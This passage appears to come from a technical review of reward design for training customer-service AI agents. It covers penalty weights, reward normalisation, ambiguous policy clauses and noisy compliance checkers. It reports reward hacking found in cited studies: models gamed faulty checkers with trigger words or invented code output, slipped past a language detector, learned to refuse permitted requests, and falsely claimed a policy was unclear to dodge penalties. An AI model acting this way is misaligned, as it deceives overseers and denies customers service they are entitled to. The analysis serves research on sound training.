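Human annotators also disagreed with one another. Three of them read 10 of the tasks, without seeing any model's decision, and marked every outcome that an agent might plausibly choose. The average task had 4.1 plausible outcomes, and the annotators disagreed about at least one of them on 9 of the 10 tasks. If one person labels the trajectories to settle such cases, the labels will look like a clear standard, even though a second annotator might well have set a different one.

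The operator's instructions about manner also affected the decisions. For all four models, agents told to be direct and apply the policy strictly refused the most returns, and agents told to be very helpful refused the fewest. The second result is unsurprising because those agents' instructions allowed them to bend small rules. Still, general instructions like these are common in operator policies, and an agent may use them to fill gaps in the specific rules.

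To test whether the ambiguity itself caused problems, the team reran 80 scenarios after adding a clarification of each ambiguous clause to the policy. A judge model rated how well the agents' conduct was grounded in the policy, and the rating rose by 0.26 on a five-point scale. Hard rules that dictated the resolution did less well than clarifications, partly because they forced agents to make decisions that contradicted the agents' own reasoning. The gain from clarification is modest, and a judge's rating doesn't show whether the agents' decisions converged.

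### What does one "yes" cover?

The airline's policy requires the agent to list the details of a booking update and obtain a yes before making it. This rule has a loophole that affects far more trajectories than the upgrade route does. The agent can list two changes together, get one yes from the customer, and then make two write calls.

On the strict reading, the agent needs a separate yes for each call, so the second call is a violation. On the looser reading, one yes is enough because the customer has confirmed both changes. The looser reading fits the wording well, because by the time it made each call, the agent had already listed the details and obtained a yes. The strict reading gives the customer a chance to stop after the first change, and a program can check it without working out which changes the customer had in mind, but it makes the agent ask more questions than most customers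 would want. Neither reading settles whether a yes remains valid after a failed call, which the shop's once-per-order rule also leaves open.

In the NOMOS runs described earlier, choosing the strict reading raised the violation rate from 36.8% to 66.3%. About 104 of the 234 recorded violations (44%) were violations only under that reading.

Yu's airline checker applies the strict reading, and Yu uses it both to select training examples and to measure violations after training. A lower violation rate would therefore show that the agent follows the strict reading more closely than before, but not how well it follows the looser one.

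The two loopholes can also occur together. Suppose the agent tells the basic economy customer that an upgrade would allow the later flight, and lists both changes with their prices. The customer says yes once, and the agent upgrades the ticket and changes the flight. The table gives the reward for this trajectory under each combination of readings. The rewards are calculated with a penalty weight of 0.5 and an answer key based on the same reading of the cabin rule as the checker.

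| Cabin that counts | What one yes covers | u | v | r = u − 0.5v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Both listed changes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Current | One write call | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Original | Both listed changes | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Original | One write call | 0 | 2 | −1 |

The last row counts two violations because the flight change breaks both rules. Yu counts refused calls, which would give one violation and a reward of −0.5. If the answer key and the checker use different readings of the cabin rule, the agent can be penalised for the same flight change it needs to make to earn the outcome reward.

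## Weighing the penalty against task success

Even when the answer key and the checker agree on what the policy means, a trainer must still decide how heavily to penalise a violation. The agent gains by breaking a rule to finish a task if the penalty is too small, and by refusing tasks it could have completed within the rules if the penalty is too large. Four designs handle this choice differently.

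- **Fixed subtraction:** r = u − λv, with a moderate λ.
- **Dominating penalty:** the same formula, with λ so large that no success can make up for a violation.
- **Success without violation:** r = u if v = 0, and r = 0 otherwise.
- **Limited violation rate:** the trainer sets the highest acceptable rate and adjusts λ during training to meet it. This is the Lagrangian method.

### One group of four attempts

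In this example, the policy allows the agent to complete the task, and four attempts end in a clean success, a success with one violation, a refusal, and a failure with one violation. The table shows each attempt's reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Attempt | u | v | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 | Success without violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success | 1 | 0 | +0.75 | +1.5 | +0.75 |
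| Violating success | 1 | 1 | +0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 |
| Violating failure | 0 | 1 | −0.75 | −1.5 | −0.25 |

The mean reward in this group is (1 − λ)/2, so the violating success has an advantage of (1 − λ)/2 and the refusal has an advantage of (λ − 1)/2. Both change sign at λ = 1, where the penalty for one violation equals the reward for one completed task. Training therefore reinforces the violating success at λ = 0.5, but at λ = 2 it discourages the violating success and reinforces the refusal.

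In other groups, the two switches come at different values. If s is the share of attempts that succeed and v̄ is the average number of violations (assumed to be below 1), then

- a violating success is above average when λ < (1 − s)/(1 − v̄)
- a refusal is above average when λ > s/v̄

Suppose that in ten attempts at a harder task, the agent refuses five times, fails with a violation four times and succeeds with a violation once. Then s is 0.1 and v̄ is 0.5, so training reinforces the violating success for any λ below 1.8 and the refusals for any λ above 0.2. Between those values, it reinforces both. The agent can't learn to complete the task without a violation from these attempts, whatever the value of λ, because none of them succeeded without one.

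The choice matters less once clean successes are common. In a group of nine clean successes and one refusal, the refusal is below average at every λ. If the tenth attempt is a violating success instead, it is below average at every λ above zero. The danger is that the agent learns to refuse before it learns to succeed cleanly. Once every attempt at a task is a refusal, the agent learns nothing more from that task. (Without any outcome reward, refusing would tie with clean success from the start.)

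### Paying only for clean successes

The success-without-violation reward never reinforces a violating success or a refusal. But it gives the same score to an agent that declines a legitimate upgrade as to one that makes a forbidden flight change (last column of the table). It also gives no signal when a group contains no violation-free success, as in the ten attempts above, where subtracting a penalty would at least have discouraged the four violating failures.

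A small deduction for violating attempts would separate them from refusals. With a deduction of 0.5, the four rewards become 1, −0.5, 0 and −0.5. Their mean is zero, so training on this group discourages both violations and neither encourages nor discourages refusal.

Some evidence supports making one reward conditional on another instead of weighting the two. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found that when one objective is much easier, a model often concentrates on it even if the trainer gives the harder one more weight. They recommend rewarding the easier objective only when the model has achieved the harder one. Their evidence comes from training models to answer maths problems correctly and briefly.

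For an agent under an operator policy, compliance is often the easier objective, since an agent that refuses everything rarely breaks a rule. Following the recommendation literally would therefore give a compliance bonus only for completed tasks. With a bonus of 0.5, the four attempts would earn 1.5, 1, 0 and 0. Refusal would earn nothing, but completing the task while breaking a rule would still earn 1, twice the compliance bonus. If a rule matters more than the task, the task reward has to depend on compliance instead.

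### When the standard deviation cancels λ

Many trainers divide each advantage by the group's standard deviation, and this can make the choice of λ irrelevant. Suppose every attempt in a group succeeds. Then

r − group mean = −λ(v − v̄)

group standard deviation = λ × standard deviation of v

A = −(v − v̄) / standard deviation of v

When all attempts at a task succeed, or all fail, the penalty weight λ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the normalised advantage, so it cancels out. For example, if one of four successful attempts contains a violation, its advantage is −1.73 and each of the others gets +0.58, whether λ is 0.01 or 100.

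In groups with both successes and failures, λ still matters, but raising it mostly reduces the influence of the outcome reward. At λ = 10, the attempts in the table have advantages of +1.09, −0.90, +0.90 and −1.09, so training reinforces the refusal 82% as strongly as the clean success. At λ = 100, the figure is 98%.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this shared denominator also makes rules affect one another when they should be independent. Raising the penalty for one rule changes the standard deviation of the combined reward, which changes the weight of the outcome reward and of every other rule. In the four-attempt group, raising λ from 0.5 to 2 doubles the standard deviation and so halves the effect of u.

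Their remedy is to normalise the outcome and the violations separately before combining them:

A = Z(u) − λZ(v)

Z means the value minus its group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation for that value (or zero if all the values are equal). In the group of four successes with one violation, λ = 0.5 now gives −0.87 for the violating attempt and +0.29 for each of the others, and doubling λ doubles both numbers. In the four-attempt group, the switch from reinforcing the violating success to reinforcing the refusal still comes at λ = 1. Separate normalisation lets λ control the strength of the penalty, but the trainer still has to choose its value.

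Liu and colleagues (2026) show that adding rewards before normalising them can hide differences between attempts. Suppose success and compliance are worth one point each, so a violating failure scores 0, a refusal scores 1 and a clean success scores 2. If the rewards are added first, a refusal paired with a violating failure gets the same advantage as a clean success paired with a violating failure. Normalising each reward separately before adding them gives the clean success twice the refusal's advantage. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves more generally that adding first discards information about how an attempt traded one objective against another.

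Separate normalisation cannot recover every such difference. Liu and colleagues also give an example with three attempts whose total scores are equal, which in policy terms could be two successes that violate the policy and one refusal. With equal weights, each attempt's two normalised scores add up to zero, although the paper presents the example as a case where its method preserves a signal.

In the tool-calling experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on two rewards, one for making the correct calls and one for following a required output format. Over five runs, normalising the rewards separately gave higher scores on both than adding them before normalising. A simpler fix, leaving out the division by the standard deviation, matched the gains in correctness, but the model failed to learn the format. The format rule is a fair stand-in for a simple operator rule, but following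 it never required the model to refuse a user's request.

Separate normalisation also makes training push harder against a flagged attempt when violations are rare, even if the checker was wrong to flag it. If one attempt in 16 breaks a rule, its Z(v) is 3.87, compared with 1 when half of the attempts break it. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that normalising rewards separately still weights them implicitly, so conflicting objectives can continue to pull the model in different directions.

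### ToolRLA's penalty of 10

*ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026) describes a commercial agent trained with a penalty larger than the rest of the reward combined. The agent helps investment advisers look up portfolios, funds and client records, and its rules forbid it to guarantee returns or recommend individual shares. An attempt can earn up to one point each for format, correctness and efficiency, and loses 10 points if it contains any violation. An otherwise perfect attempt that breaks a rule therefore scores −7, while no compliant attempt scores below 0. The penalty applies once per attempt, so a second violation in the same attempt does not lower the score further.

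Liu reports that a penalty of 5 was insufficient and that 20 brought no further gain. The ranking of attempts can't explain this, because any penalty above 3 already ranks every violating attempt below every compliant one. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) found a similar middle range in a control task, where the smallest of five penalties between 100 and 1,000 gave too little signal and the largest destabilised training. Those runs used a single random seed, and the penalty values are specific to that task's reward scale.

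The reward for a refusal in ToolRLA is surprisingly high. Under the formulas, a well-formed refusal earns the format point and, because it takes no unnecessary steps, the efficiency point. That is only one point less than a perfect answer earns, while a violation loses 10 points. ToolRLA also divides by the group's standard deviation, so if the four attempts in the table were scored this way, training would reinforce the refusal 82% as strongly as the clean success.

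The following results come from ToolRLA's internal benchmark of 500 queries.

| System | Violation rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Previous system of several models | 12.0% | 62% |
| Agent trained on example trajectories | 10.5% | 68% |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning on success alone | 6.5% | 82% |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning with the penalty, but a simpler correctness score | 6.2% | 80% |
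| Full ToolRLA | 0.8% | 91% |

The reported fall from 12% to 0.8% therefore compares two different systems. The closest test of the penalty is the difference between 6.5% and 6.2%, and even the rewards behind those two figures differ in more than the penalty. The full system multiplies three parts of the correctness score, whereas the simpler version adds them, so in the full system an invented tool name reduces the whole score to zero. The full system also has a further training stage, in which the agent learns from 2,038 pairs of answers that compliance officers compared.

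Liu credits this last stage with most of the improvement in compliance. That is plausible, because the officers could reject answers that the checker passed. For example, when asked about a client's withdrawals, the agent added that the client "may be losing confidence in the market". The checker, which looked for forbidden patterns and used a small classifier for subtler cases, missed this unsupported guess. After 1,000 training steps, the checker flagged less than 3% of attempts, so the penalty rarely applied.

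The paper doesn't establish how much the compliance penalty contributed to the final violation rate of 0.8%. Liu ran ablations that removed one component at a time. Without the penalty, task completion fell from 88% to 87%, and the rate of tool errors stayed at 15%. Liu writes that violations rose, but the ablation table doesn't include violation rates. It is also unclear how often the full reward led to violations before the officers' comparisons.

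The comparisons initially raised the agent's rate of unnecessary refusals to 8%. Adding about 300 pairs that favoured helpful answers over overcautious ones, and a setting that kept the agent closer to its earlier behaviour, reduced the rate to 1.5%.

All these figures are Liu's own, and outsiders cannot repeat the benchmark because it contains private data. The abstract lists the fall in violations among the results of a three-month deployment with more than 80 advisers, but the production table does not include violations. It covers retries, abandoned sessions, query volume, satisfaction and handling time.

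### Limiting the violation rate

With the Lagrangian method, the trainer chooses d, the highest acceptable violation rate, instead of λ. The goal is to make the average outcome reward as high as possible while keeping the average violation rate, V, at or below d. After each batch of attempts, the trainer updates λ using the rule that Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, apply to a simulated maze:

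λ ← max(0, λ + α(V − d))

Here α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose λ starts at 0.5, α is 2 and the limit is 2%. If 12% of attempts in the first batch contain a violation, λ rises to 0.7. If 7% do in the second batch, λ rises to 0.8, and if 1% do in the third, λ falls to 0.78.

A company may find it easier to choose an acceptable violation rate than to set a penalty in units of reward. But the limit applies to the rate the checker measures, which includes false alarms. If the checker flags 5% of compliant attempts, the agent can meet a 2% limit only by changing behaviour that was already compliant, and the penalty weight λ keeps rising until it does.

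Girgis and colleagues give each rule its own limit and its own λ. They also scale all the weights, including the outcome reward's, to add up to one, so one rule can dominate when necessary without its weight growing indefinitely. In a simulated grid where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or running down its battery, they set both limits at 1% and trained for 512,000 episodes. Normalising each component separately made learning more stable than combining the rewards first. Compliance also improved in driving and maths tasks, but none of these tests involved a written policy or a customer who wanted something forbidden.

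A limit on the average does not protect individual customers. An airline that handles 10,000 conversations at a 2% limit accepts up to 200 violations, and nothing in the method prevents all of them from being unauthorised refunds. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) compared a Lagrangian controller with one that had a separate program to override dangerous actions, using simulated machines such as an inverted pendulum and a small drone. Both used the same safety condition, but the Lagrangian controller had a hard-violation rate of up to 35% even at its best checkpoint. In a customer-service agent, a gate would do the overriding.

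The other problem is oscillation. While the violation rate is above the limit, λ keeps rising, so it may be too high by the time the agent complies. The agent then becomes overcautious, λ gradually falls, and violations return. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate this with a simple problem in which one side maximises a quantity that the other minimises. With one variable on each side, the updates can be written as

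x ← x + αy

y ← y − αx

where both use the old values. The solution is x = 0, y = 0. But each step multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + α²), which is always greater than 1, so the two variables circle the solution in a widening spiral. In the standard theory, the average over many steps can still approach the solution. That is little help to a company, which deploys the model from the end of training and not an average of all the models along the way.

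Li and colleagues propose predicting the next update for both the agent and λ, then using that prediction to correct the current update. They prove that this method converges when the trainer can choose any distribution over answers. For a model with a fixed set of parameters, they prove only that it converges to somewhere near the solution.

### Keeping the penalty fixed

Some researchers prefer not to adjust λ at all. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to the Lagrangian method because it needs continual tuning and guarantees compliance only on average over training. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.) They keep λ fixed and penalise only the amount by which the average harm score exceeds the limit:

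average reward − λ × max(0, average harm − d)

Their theorem shows that if every reward is at most R in absolute value and the penalty weight λ is at least R/ε, the best solution exceeds the limit by at most ε. For example, if the outcome reward is between 0 and 1, the agent can gain at most 1 by breaking rules. If λ is 100, exceeding the limit by more than 0.01 incurs a penalty greater than 1, which outweighs any possible gain.

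The guarantee is less useful in practice than it looks. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ, not one calculated from the theorem. The theorem also describes the best possible solution, which training may not find. With group-relative advantages, a λ of 100 would leave the outcome reward with almost no influence, as calculated earlier.

They acknowledge that their method also limits the average harm across answers, because enforcing safety on every answer would make training brittle. They describe harmlessness as non-negotiable, but a further harmful answer isn't penalised while the average stays below the limit. Human evaluators preferred their model's answers in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. But the researchers had also replaced the model that scores harm, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the fixed penalty.

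*CARL*, a method for training language models to make plans, also uses a fixed weight, but it gives a bonus for attention to the rules instead of a penalty for breaking them. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, compute how likely the model is to write its plan when the prompt includes the constraints and when it does not. The bonus grows with the difference:

reward = task reward + 0.001 × difference between the two distributions

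TravelPlanner is a benchmark in which a model plans trips that must meet budgets and other constraints. On its 180 test cases, an 8-billion-parameter model met every constraint in 56.1% of plans after training with the bonus, compared with 45.0% after training on the task reward alone, a difference of about 20 plans. The gains were smaller on a block-stacking benchmark (77.2% against 73.8%) and on a tool-use benchmark.

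The bonus rewards plans that change in response to the constraints, even if they change in the wrong direction, so a model that read "no flights" and booked more flights would also earn it. In TravelPlanner, the task reward favours changes in the right direction, because a plan succeeds only if it meets the constraints. But a final database check wouldn't show that an agent had acted without a customer's confirmation. An operator's trainer could compare the agent's behaviour with and without the policy in its prompt, but an agent that refused everything when it saw the policy would also score highly.

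### Should serious and trivial rules carry different weights?

The count v gives an unverified account change the same cost as a message that combines text with a tool call. A trainer can avoid this by giving each rule its own penalty weight:

r = u − (λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + ...)

The earlier run with the duplicate bookings had four combined messages. If each carried a weight of 0.02, the run would score 0.92 instead of −1. If skipping the identity check carried a weight of 2, an otherwise successful run that skipped it and changed a stranger's account would score −1, well below a refusal.

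The airline's policy doesn't rank its rules, so someone has to choose those weights. A trainer who treats the ban on subjective comments as trivial makes a decision that belongs to the company. The correct weight may also vary within a single rule. Failing to confirm a cabin change is less serious than failing to confirm a cancellation that the customer can't reverse, and an unauthorised refund of 5,000 dollars is worse than one of 50.

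Frequent minor violations can also outweigh rare serious ones. The highest counts for any one model in Sharma and colleagues' audit were 449 combined messages and seven unverified account changes. With weights of 0.02 per message and 1 per account change, an agent with both counts would lose 8.98 for the messages but only 7 for the account changes. Capping the total deduction for minor violations in each attempt would limit this effect.

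Severity weights also cancel out when the trainer divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four attempts succeed and differ only in that one contains a combined message, that attempt's advantage is −1.73, the same as if it had skipped the identity check instead. Small weights therefore work as intended only if the trainer omits the division or normalises in a way that preserves them.

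Setting a separate limit for each rule avoids having to choose penalty weights, and it suits companies that would accept some lapses of style but almost no unauthorised refunds. Low limits are hard to enforce during training, though. If an agent breaks a rule in exactly 0.1% of attempts, and that is the limit, a batch of 512 attempts will contain a violation about 40% of the time. One violation puts the measured rate at about 0.2%, twice the limit, so the penalty weight λ would move up and down mostly by chance.

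A conditional reward is more practical for rules that a company would not want broken even to complete a task. An attempt with a serious violation could score −0.5, whatever else it achieved. Any other attempt could score u minus 0.02 for each minor violation, with the total deduction capped at 0.2. A successful attempt with minor violations would then score at least 0.8, and a clean refusal would score 0. The agent could therefore never gain by breaking a serious rule or by refusing a task to avoid a minor violation.

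Some minor rules don't need a penalty because software can enforce them. For example, if a rule forbids combining text with a tool call in one message, the software that receives the agent's output can reject the message and prompt the agent to resend it.

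## What wrong and disputed penalties teach

Whatever the penalty weight, the agent loses reward when the checker flags something, which isn't always when the agent breaks a rule. Suppose the checker flags a violating action with probability t, its catch rate, and a compliant action with probability f, its false-alarm rate. Each flag costs λ. On average, the violating action then costs λt and the compliant one λf, so the penalty separates them by

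λt − λf = λ(t − f)

Suppose the penalty λ is 0.5, and the checker flags violations with probability t = 0.9 and compliant actions with probability f = 0.05. The average penalty is then 0.45 for the violation and 0.025 for the compliant action, a difference of 0.425, compared with 0.5 for a perfect checker. Random errors therefore weaken the training signal against violations, but they don't reverse it as long as t is greater than f. If t and f are equal, the penalty doesn't distinguish violations from compliant actions, and if f is greater, training favours the violation.

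The difference can be small for real checkers. For the PROBE judge, t was about 0.90 and f about 0.73, so t − f was 0.17. For the committee of models that checked ClawsBench runs, it was 0.12. A penalty based on either checker would have kept less than a fifth of its intended effect.

Raising λ doesn't fix this, because it increases the random variation in reward by the same factor as the average gap between violating and compliant actions.

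### When refusing pays better

False alarms also affect the choice between acting and refusing. Suppose a customer asks for something the policy permits, which takes one write call, and the agent succeeds in 60% of its attempts. If the checker wrongly flags the call with probability f, the average reward for trying is

0.6 − λf

A refusal earns 0, so refusing earns more than attempting the task once the false-alarm rate f exceeds 0.6/λ. At λ = 10, the size of ToolRLA's penalty, that threshold is 6%. Sixteen rules that each wrongly flag 1.3% of compliant attempts would together flag about 19%, three times the threshold. At λ = 0.5, attempting the task always earns more, because even a flag on every attempt leaves an average reward of 0.1.

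The threshold also depends on how often the agent succeeds at the task. Early in training, when it might succeed in only 10% of attempts, a false-alarm rate above 20% makes refusing better even at λ = 0.5. The threshold is also lower for tasks with more write calls. With five permitted calls, 60% success and λ = 10, it is 1.2% per call.

The relevant f is the one for the particular call. The compiled basic economy rule described earlier flags permitted cabin upgrades, so f is close to 1 for that action, and any λ above about 0.6 makes refusing the better choice. All of this is inferred from the reward formula, and no experiment has confirmed it for operator policies.

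### Experiments with random errors

Researchers have run many experiments on training with faulty checkers, but mostly on maths and programming. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of checker errors and their effects. Of the 46 that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. They write that training studies of checkers for agents "do not yet exist", so none of the experiments below used policy violations. ToolRLA was trained with a compliance checker, but its reported comparisons don't vary the checker's errors.

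Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the same difference, t − f, for checkers that mark answers right or wrong. They tested it by training a 3-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 Python programming problems and randomly flipping correct verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt. The table gives the results after training, averaged over five runs, with wrong programs in place of violations.

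| Wrong programs rejected (t) | Right programs rejected (f) | t − f | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 80% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 40% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changed where the formula predicts, and a checker only slightly worse than chance ruined the model. Rad and colleagues also predict that random errors only slow training, so a noisy run with t above f should eventually match a clean one. Their runs were too short to confirm this. In their analysis, the prediction fails if the trainer adds a term that keeps the model close to its starting behaviour, as many trainers do.

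At the same t − f, accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting right ones. This may not carry over to customer service, because an agent there can avoid the risk of a false alarm by declining to make a write call, whereas a model that declines to write a program fails the problem.

The way errors are spread within a group of attempts also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short Python problems. Reversing the verdicts on all attempts at a problem together, with a probability of 10%, gave a final score of 0.883, against 0.884 without errors. Reversing the verdicts on individual attempts at the same rate gave 0.863. Reversing a whole group only changes the sign of its advantages. If this happens with probability p, an attempt's average advantage is (1 − 2p)A, where A is its advantage without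 errors, and the sign stays correct as long as p is below 0.5. Individual reversals change which attempts rank above which. The comparison is tentative because the 0.863 score comes from only two runs.

The same reasoning applies to penalties. If a checker wrongly flags every attempt at a task exactly once, subtracting the group mean cancels the penalty, so the error does no harm. It does harm when only some attempts are flagged. For example, a wrong flag on a write call penalises attempts that make the call but not attempts that refuse the task.

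Experiments on Qwen models may overstate how much reward error a model can tolerate in training. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised one Qwen model's maths score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems.

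### Errors that follow a pattern

A faulty rule makes the same mistake every time, so the agent can learn to trigger or avoid that mistake. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this by training models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract decimals. They introduced specific faults into an accurate checker.

In one experiment, the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and still did most of the sums correctly. When the word was "python", the model wrote something resembling code and invented the output. Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 85.6% with the accurate checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault and 0.6% with the "python" fault. Egashira and colleagues attribute the gap to how often the model already produced the rewarded behaviour and whether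 that behaviour went with right or wrong answers.

An agent trained against a judge that doesn't penalise violations when the conversation is pleasant might resemble the "Certainly" model, and stop improving at compliance once its conversations were pleasant enough. This is only a guess based on the arithmetic task.

The models also found ways around false alarms. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, the Qwen model switched to Chinese, and the other model inserted repetitive English words that got past the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. An agent that keeps being penalised for permitted upgrades can avoid the penalty more easily, by no longer offering upgrades.

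Error rates measured before training are a poor guide to these outcomes. In another experiment, the checker accepted answers close enough to the correct one. Halving the accepted range to cover only errors in one direction lowered the initial error rate but gave worse results. Error rates are still of some use, since Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left a model worse than it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it.

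More training doesn't reliably help either. Egashira and colleagues used the accurate checker for some of the steps. Using it every tenth step rescued most of the stalled runs, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. If the accurate checker is a person reading transcripts, they would have to read half the training data to prevent that collapse.

### When two readings compete

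If the trainer reads a disputed clause in a way the company didn't intend, the result is a systematic error. Suppose an airline meant one yes from the user to cover two changes. A checker that requires a separate yes for each write call would train the agent to ask twice, and more data would make it do so more reliably.

Inconsistent scoring pulls the agent in both directions. In the upgrade loophole, the agent can upgrade a basic economy ticket and then change the flight, or it can refuse. Suppose a share q of the training tasks follow the restrictive reading, the rest follow the permissive one, and nothing in the request reveals which applies. Under the permissive reading, upgrading earns 1 and refusing 0. Under the restrictive reading, upgrading earns −λ and refusing 1. The averages are

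upgrading: (1 − q) − λq

refusing: q

Upgrading earns more reward when q is below 1/(2 + λ), which is 40% at λ = 0.5 and about 8% at λ = 10. The penalty weight λ would then affect how the agent reads the clause, although nobody chose it for that purpose. If the trainer divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, and the attempts in each group differ only in this choice, the size of the penalty has no effect and the agent learns the more common reading.

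Requests usually differ in some detail, and the agent may learn from that detail instead. In the two original τ²-bench tasks with opposite answers, one customer wants a nonstop flight and the other has a family emergency. An agent trained on both could learn to refuse people with emergencies. This is also an inference, but Egashira and colleagues' models did learn whatever feature earned the reward.

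### Settling the clause

The most complete remedy is to repair the policy text. Cao argues that one clarifying sentence settles every task that depends on a clause, including tasks nobody has written yet, and recommends auditing the policy before anyone writes answer keys. Someone at the company has to decide what it wants, and the trainer then has to recheck the affected answer keys and rules. Drafters will also miss cases. But the deployed agent works from the same text, so a repair helps customers as well as training.

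If the company doesn't want to decide what the clause means, the trainer can accept several actions as correct, which Cao also recommends for policies that are truly underspecified. In the upgrade case, both the changed flight and the untouched booking would earn u = 1. Someone has to list every acceptable outcome, and people found about four plausible ones for the average DRIP-R task. If refusal is on the list, it will probably be the easiest way to earn full reward.

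If the reward accepts both actions, the agent may still end up taking only one. In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model of training, when several answers earn the same reward, the AI gradually settles on the one it already favoured. The airline would get a consistent agent, but the agent's reading of the policy would come from the starting model's habits.

### Softening the penalty

A trainer can also penalise behaviour only if it breaks the rule under every defensible reading. In the NOMOS airline runs, this would drop the roughly 104 violations that depend on the strict reading of the confirmation rule. About 130 that break the rule under either reading would remain. But the agent would learn nothing from the penalty about the disputed cases, and it may carry a habit from them into clear ones.

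The greater risk is in how the trainer decides that a clause is disputed. If a judge decides from the transcript, the agent can write that the policy is unclear on this point, and training will reinforce that claim whenever the judge accepts it and waives the penalty. It is safer to list the disputed situations from the policy text before training starts, although a trainer who wants a lower violation rate still has an incentive to add inconvenient clauses to the list.

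Scaling the penalty by the share of judges who flag an action avoids a fixed list. If three of five judges flag an action and λ is 0.5, the penalty is 0.3. Averaging judges with the same error rates makes the penalty less erratic, but the expected difference in penalty between violations and compliant actions stays at λ(t − f), where t is the share of violations each judge catches and f is the share of compliant actions each wrongly flags. A majority vote can widen that difference. If three independent judges each catch 80% of violations and wrongly flag 20% of compliant actions, their majority vote would catch about 90% and wrongly flag about 10%.

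But judges are far from independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models amounted to about two independent votes, and they report that nobody has tested methods for combining judges in reinforcement learning. Each judge also adds a model call for every attempt.

Disagreement between judges doesn't reliably show that a clause is unclear. When Borkakoty and colleagues had pairs of people rate the same DRIP-R conversations on five-point scales, the two scores were identical only 23% of the time but within one point 72% of the time. Some of that disagreement probably comes from the scale. Judges can also all agree on a reading that the company never intended.

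### Rewarding questions and escalation

Borkakoty and colleagues point out that organisations have developed escalation procedures, audits and precedents for cases where a rule is unclear, and that AI agents may work without them. A trainer could therefore reward the agent for handing a disputed case to a human.

A flat reward for transfers is easy to exploit. If every transfer earns 0.5, the agent gains by transferring any task on which it expects to earn less. With 60% success, λ = 10 and a false-alarm rate of 2%, a permitted request earns only 0.4 on average, so the agent would transfer even clear requests to staff. Rewarding transfers only in tasks already marked as disputed limits this problem. The airline's policy also allows transfers only for requests outside what the agent can do. The company would have to change that clause first, or the trainer might be rewarding a violation.

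Asking the customer doesn't solve the problem either. The customer can confirm a price but can't say what the airline meant by "basic economy".

A better design might give the agent a tool for asking a supervisor. After the supervisor gives a ruling, the agent carries on and receives the normal reward for the attempt minus a small deduction. Suppose the deduction is 0.1, λ is 0.5 and the agent can carry out either action without error. Asking then raises the agent's expected reward whenever it estimates the chance of the restrictive reading at between about 7% and 90%. The agent gets no reward just for claiming that a rule is unclear. But every question takes up someone's time after deployment, and someone still has to settle the clause for the training tasks so that the simulated supervisor can give rulings. This proposal is based on the arithmetic and has not been tested.

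### Correcting for known error rates

If the trainer knows t and f, it is possible to adjust the count of violations so that it is right on average:

corrected v = (flag − f) / (t − f)

Here flag is 1 if the checker flagged the action and 0 if it didn't. The result averages 1 for violations and 0 for compliant actions. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.05, a flag counts as 1.12 violations and its absence as −0.06. With the PROBE judge's rates, a flag counts as about 1.6 and its absence as −4.3. Any action that judge didn't flag would earn a bonus larger than the penalty for four violations, so individual rewards would be mostly noise.

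Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive this correction for maths answers, along with a steadier one that needs only f. The second method gives accepted answers a weight of f and rejected ones a weight of f − 1. The weights for correct answers then average zero, and wrong answers become less likely. To estimate f during training, they had a second model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. With these rechecks, the second method raised the average score on six maths tests by 1.4 to 2.4 points for four models. It also helped when the false-alarm rate depended on the format of the answer.

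Policy penalties raise two problems that maths answers don't. The first concerns when the reward is corrected. Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation can cancel a correction, so Cai and colleagues apply theirs after that step. In a group with both successes and failures, correcting every attempt's reward beforehand has the same effect as raising λ to λ/(t − f), which makes refusing more attractive. The second problem is that the formula would credit a refusal with f/(t − f) of the penalty for a violation, even though a refusal contains no write call for the checker to flag wrongly. A trainer could avoid this by correcting only write calls. Both points follow from the formula, and the maths experiments don't test them.

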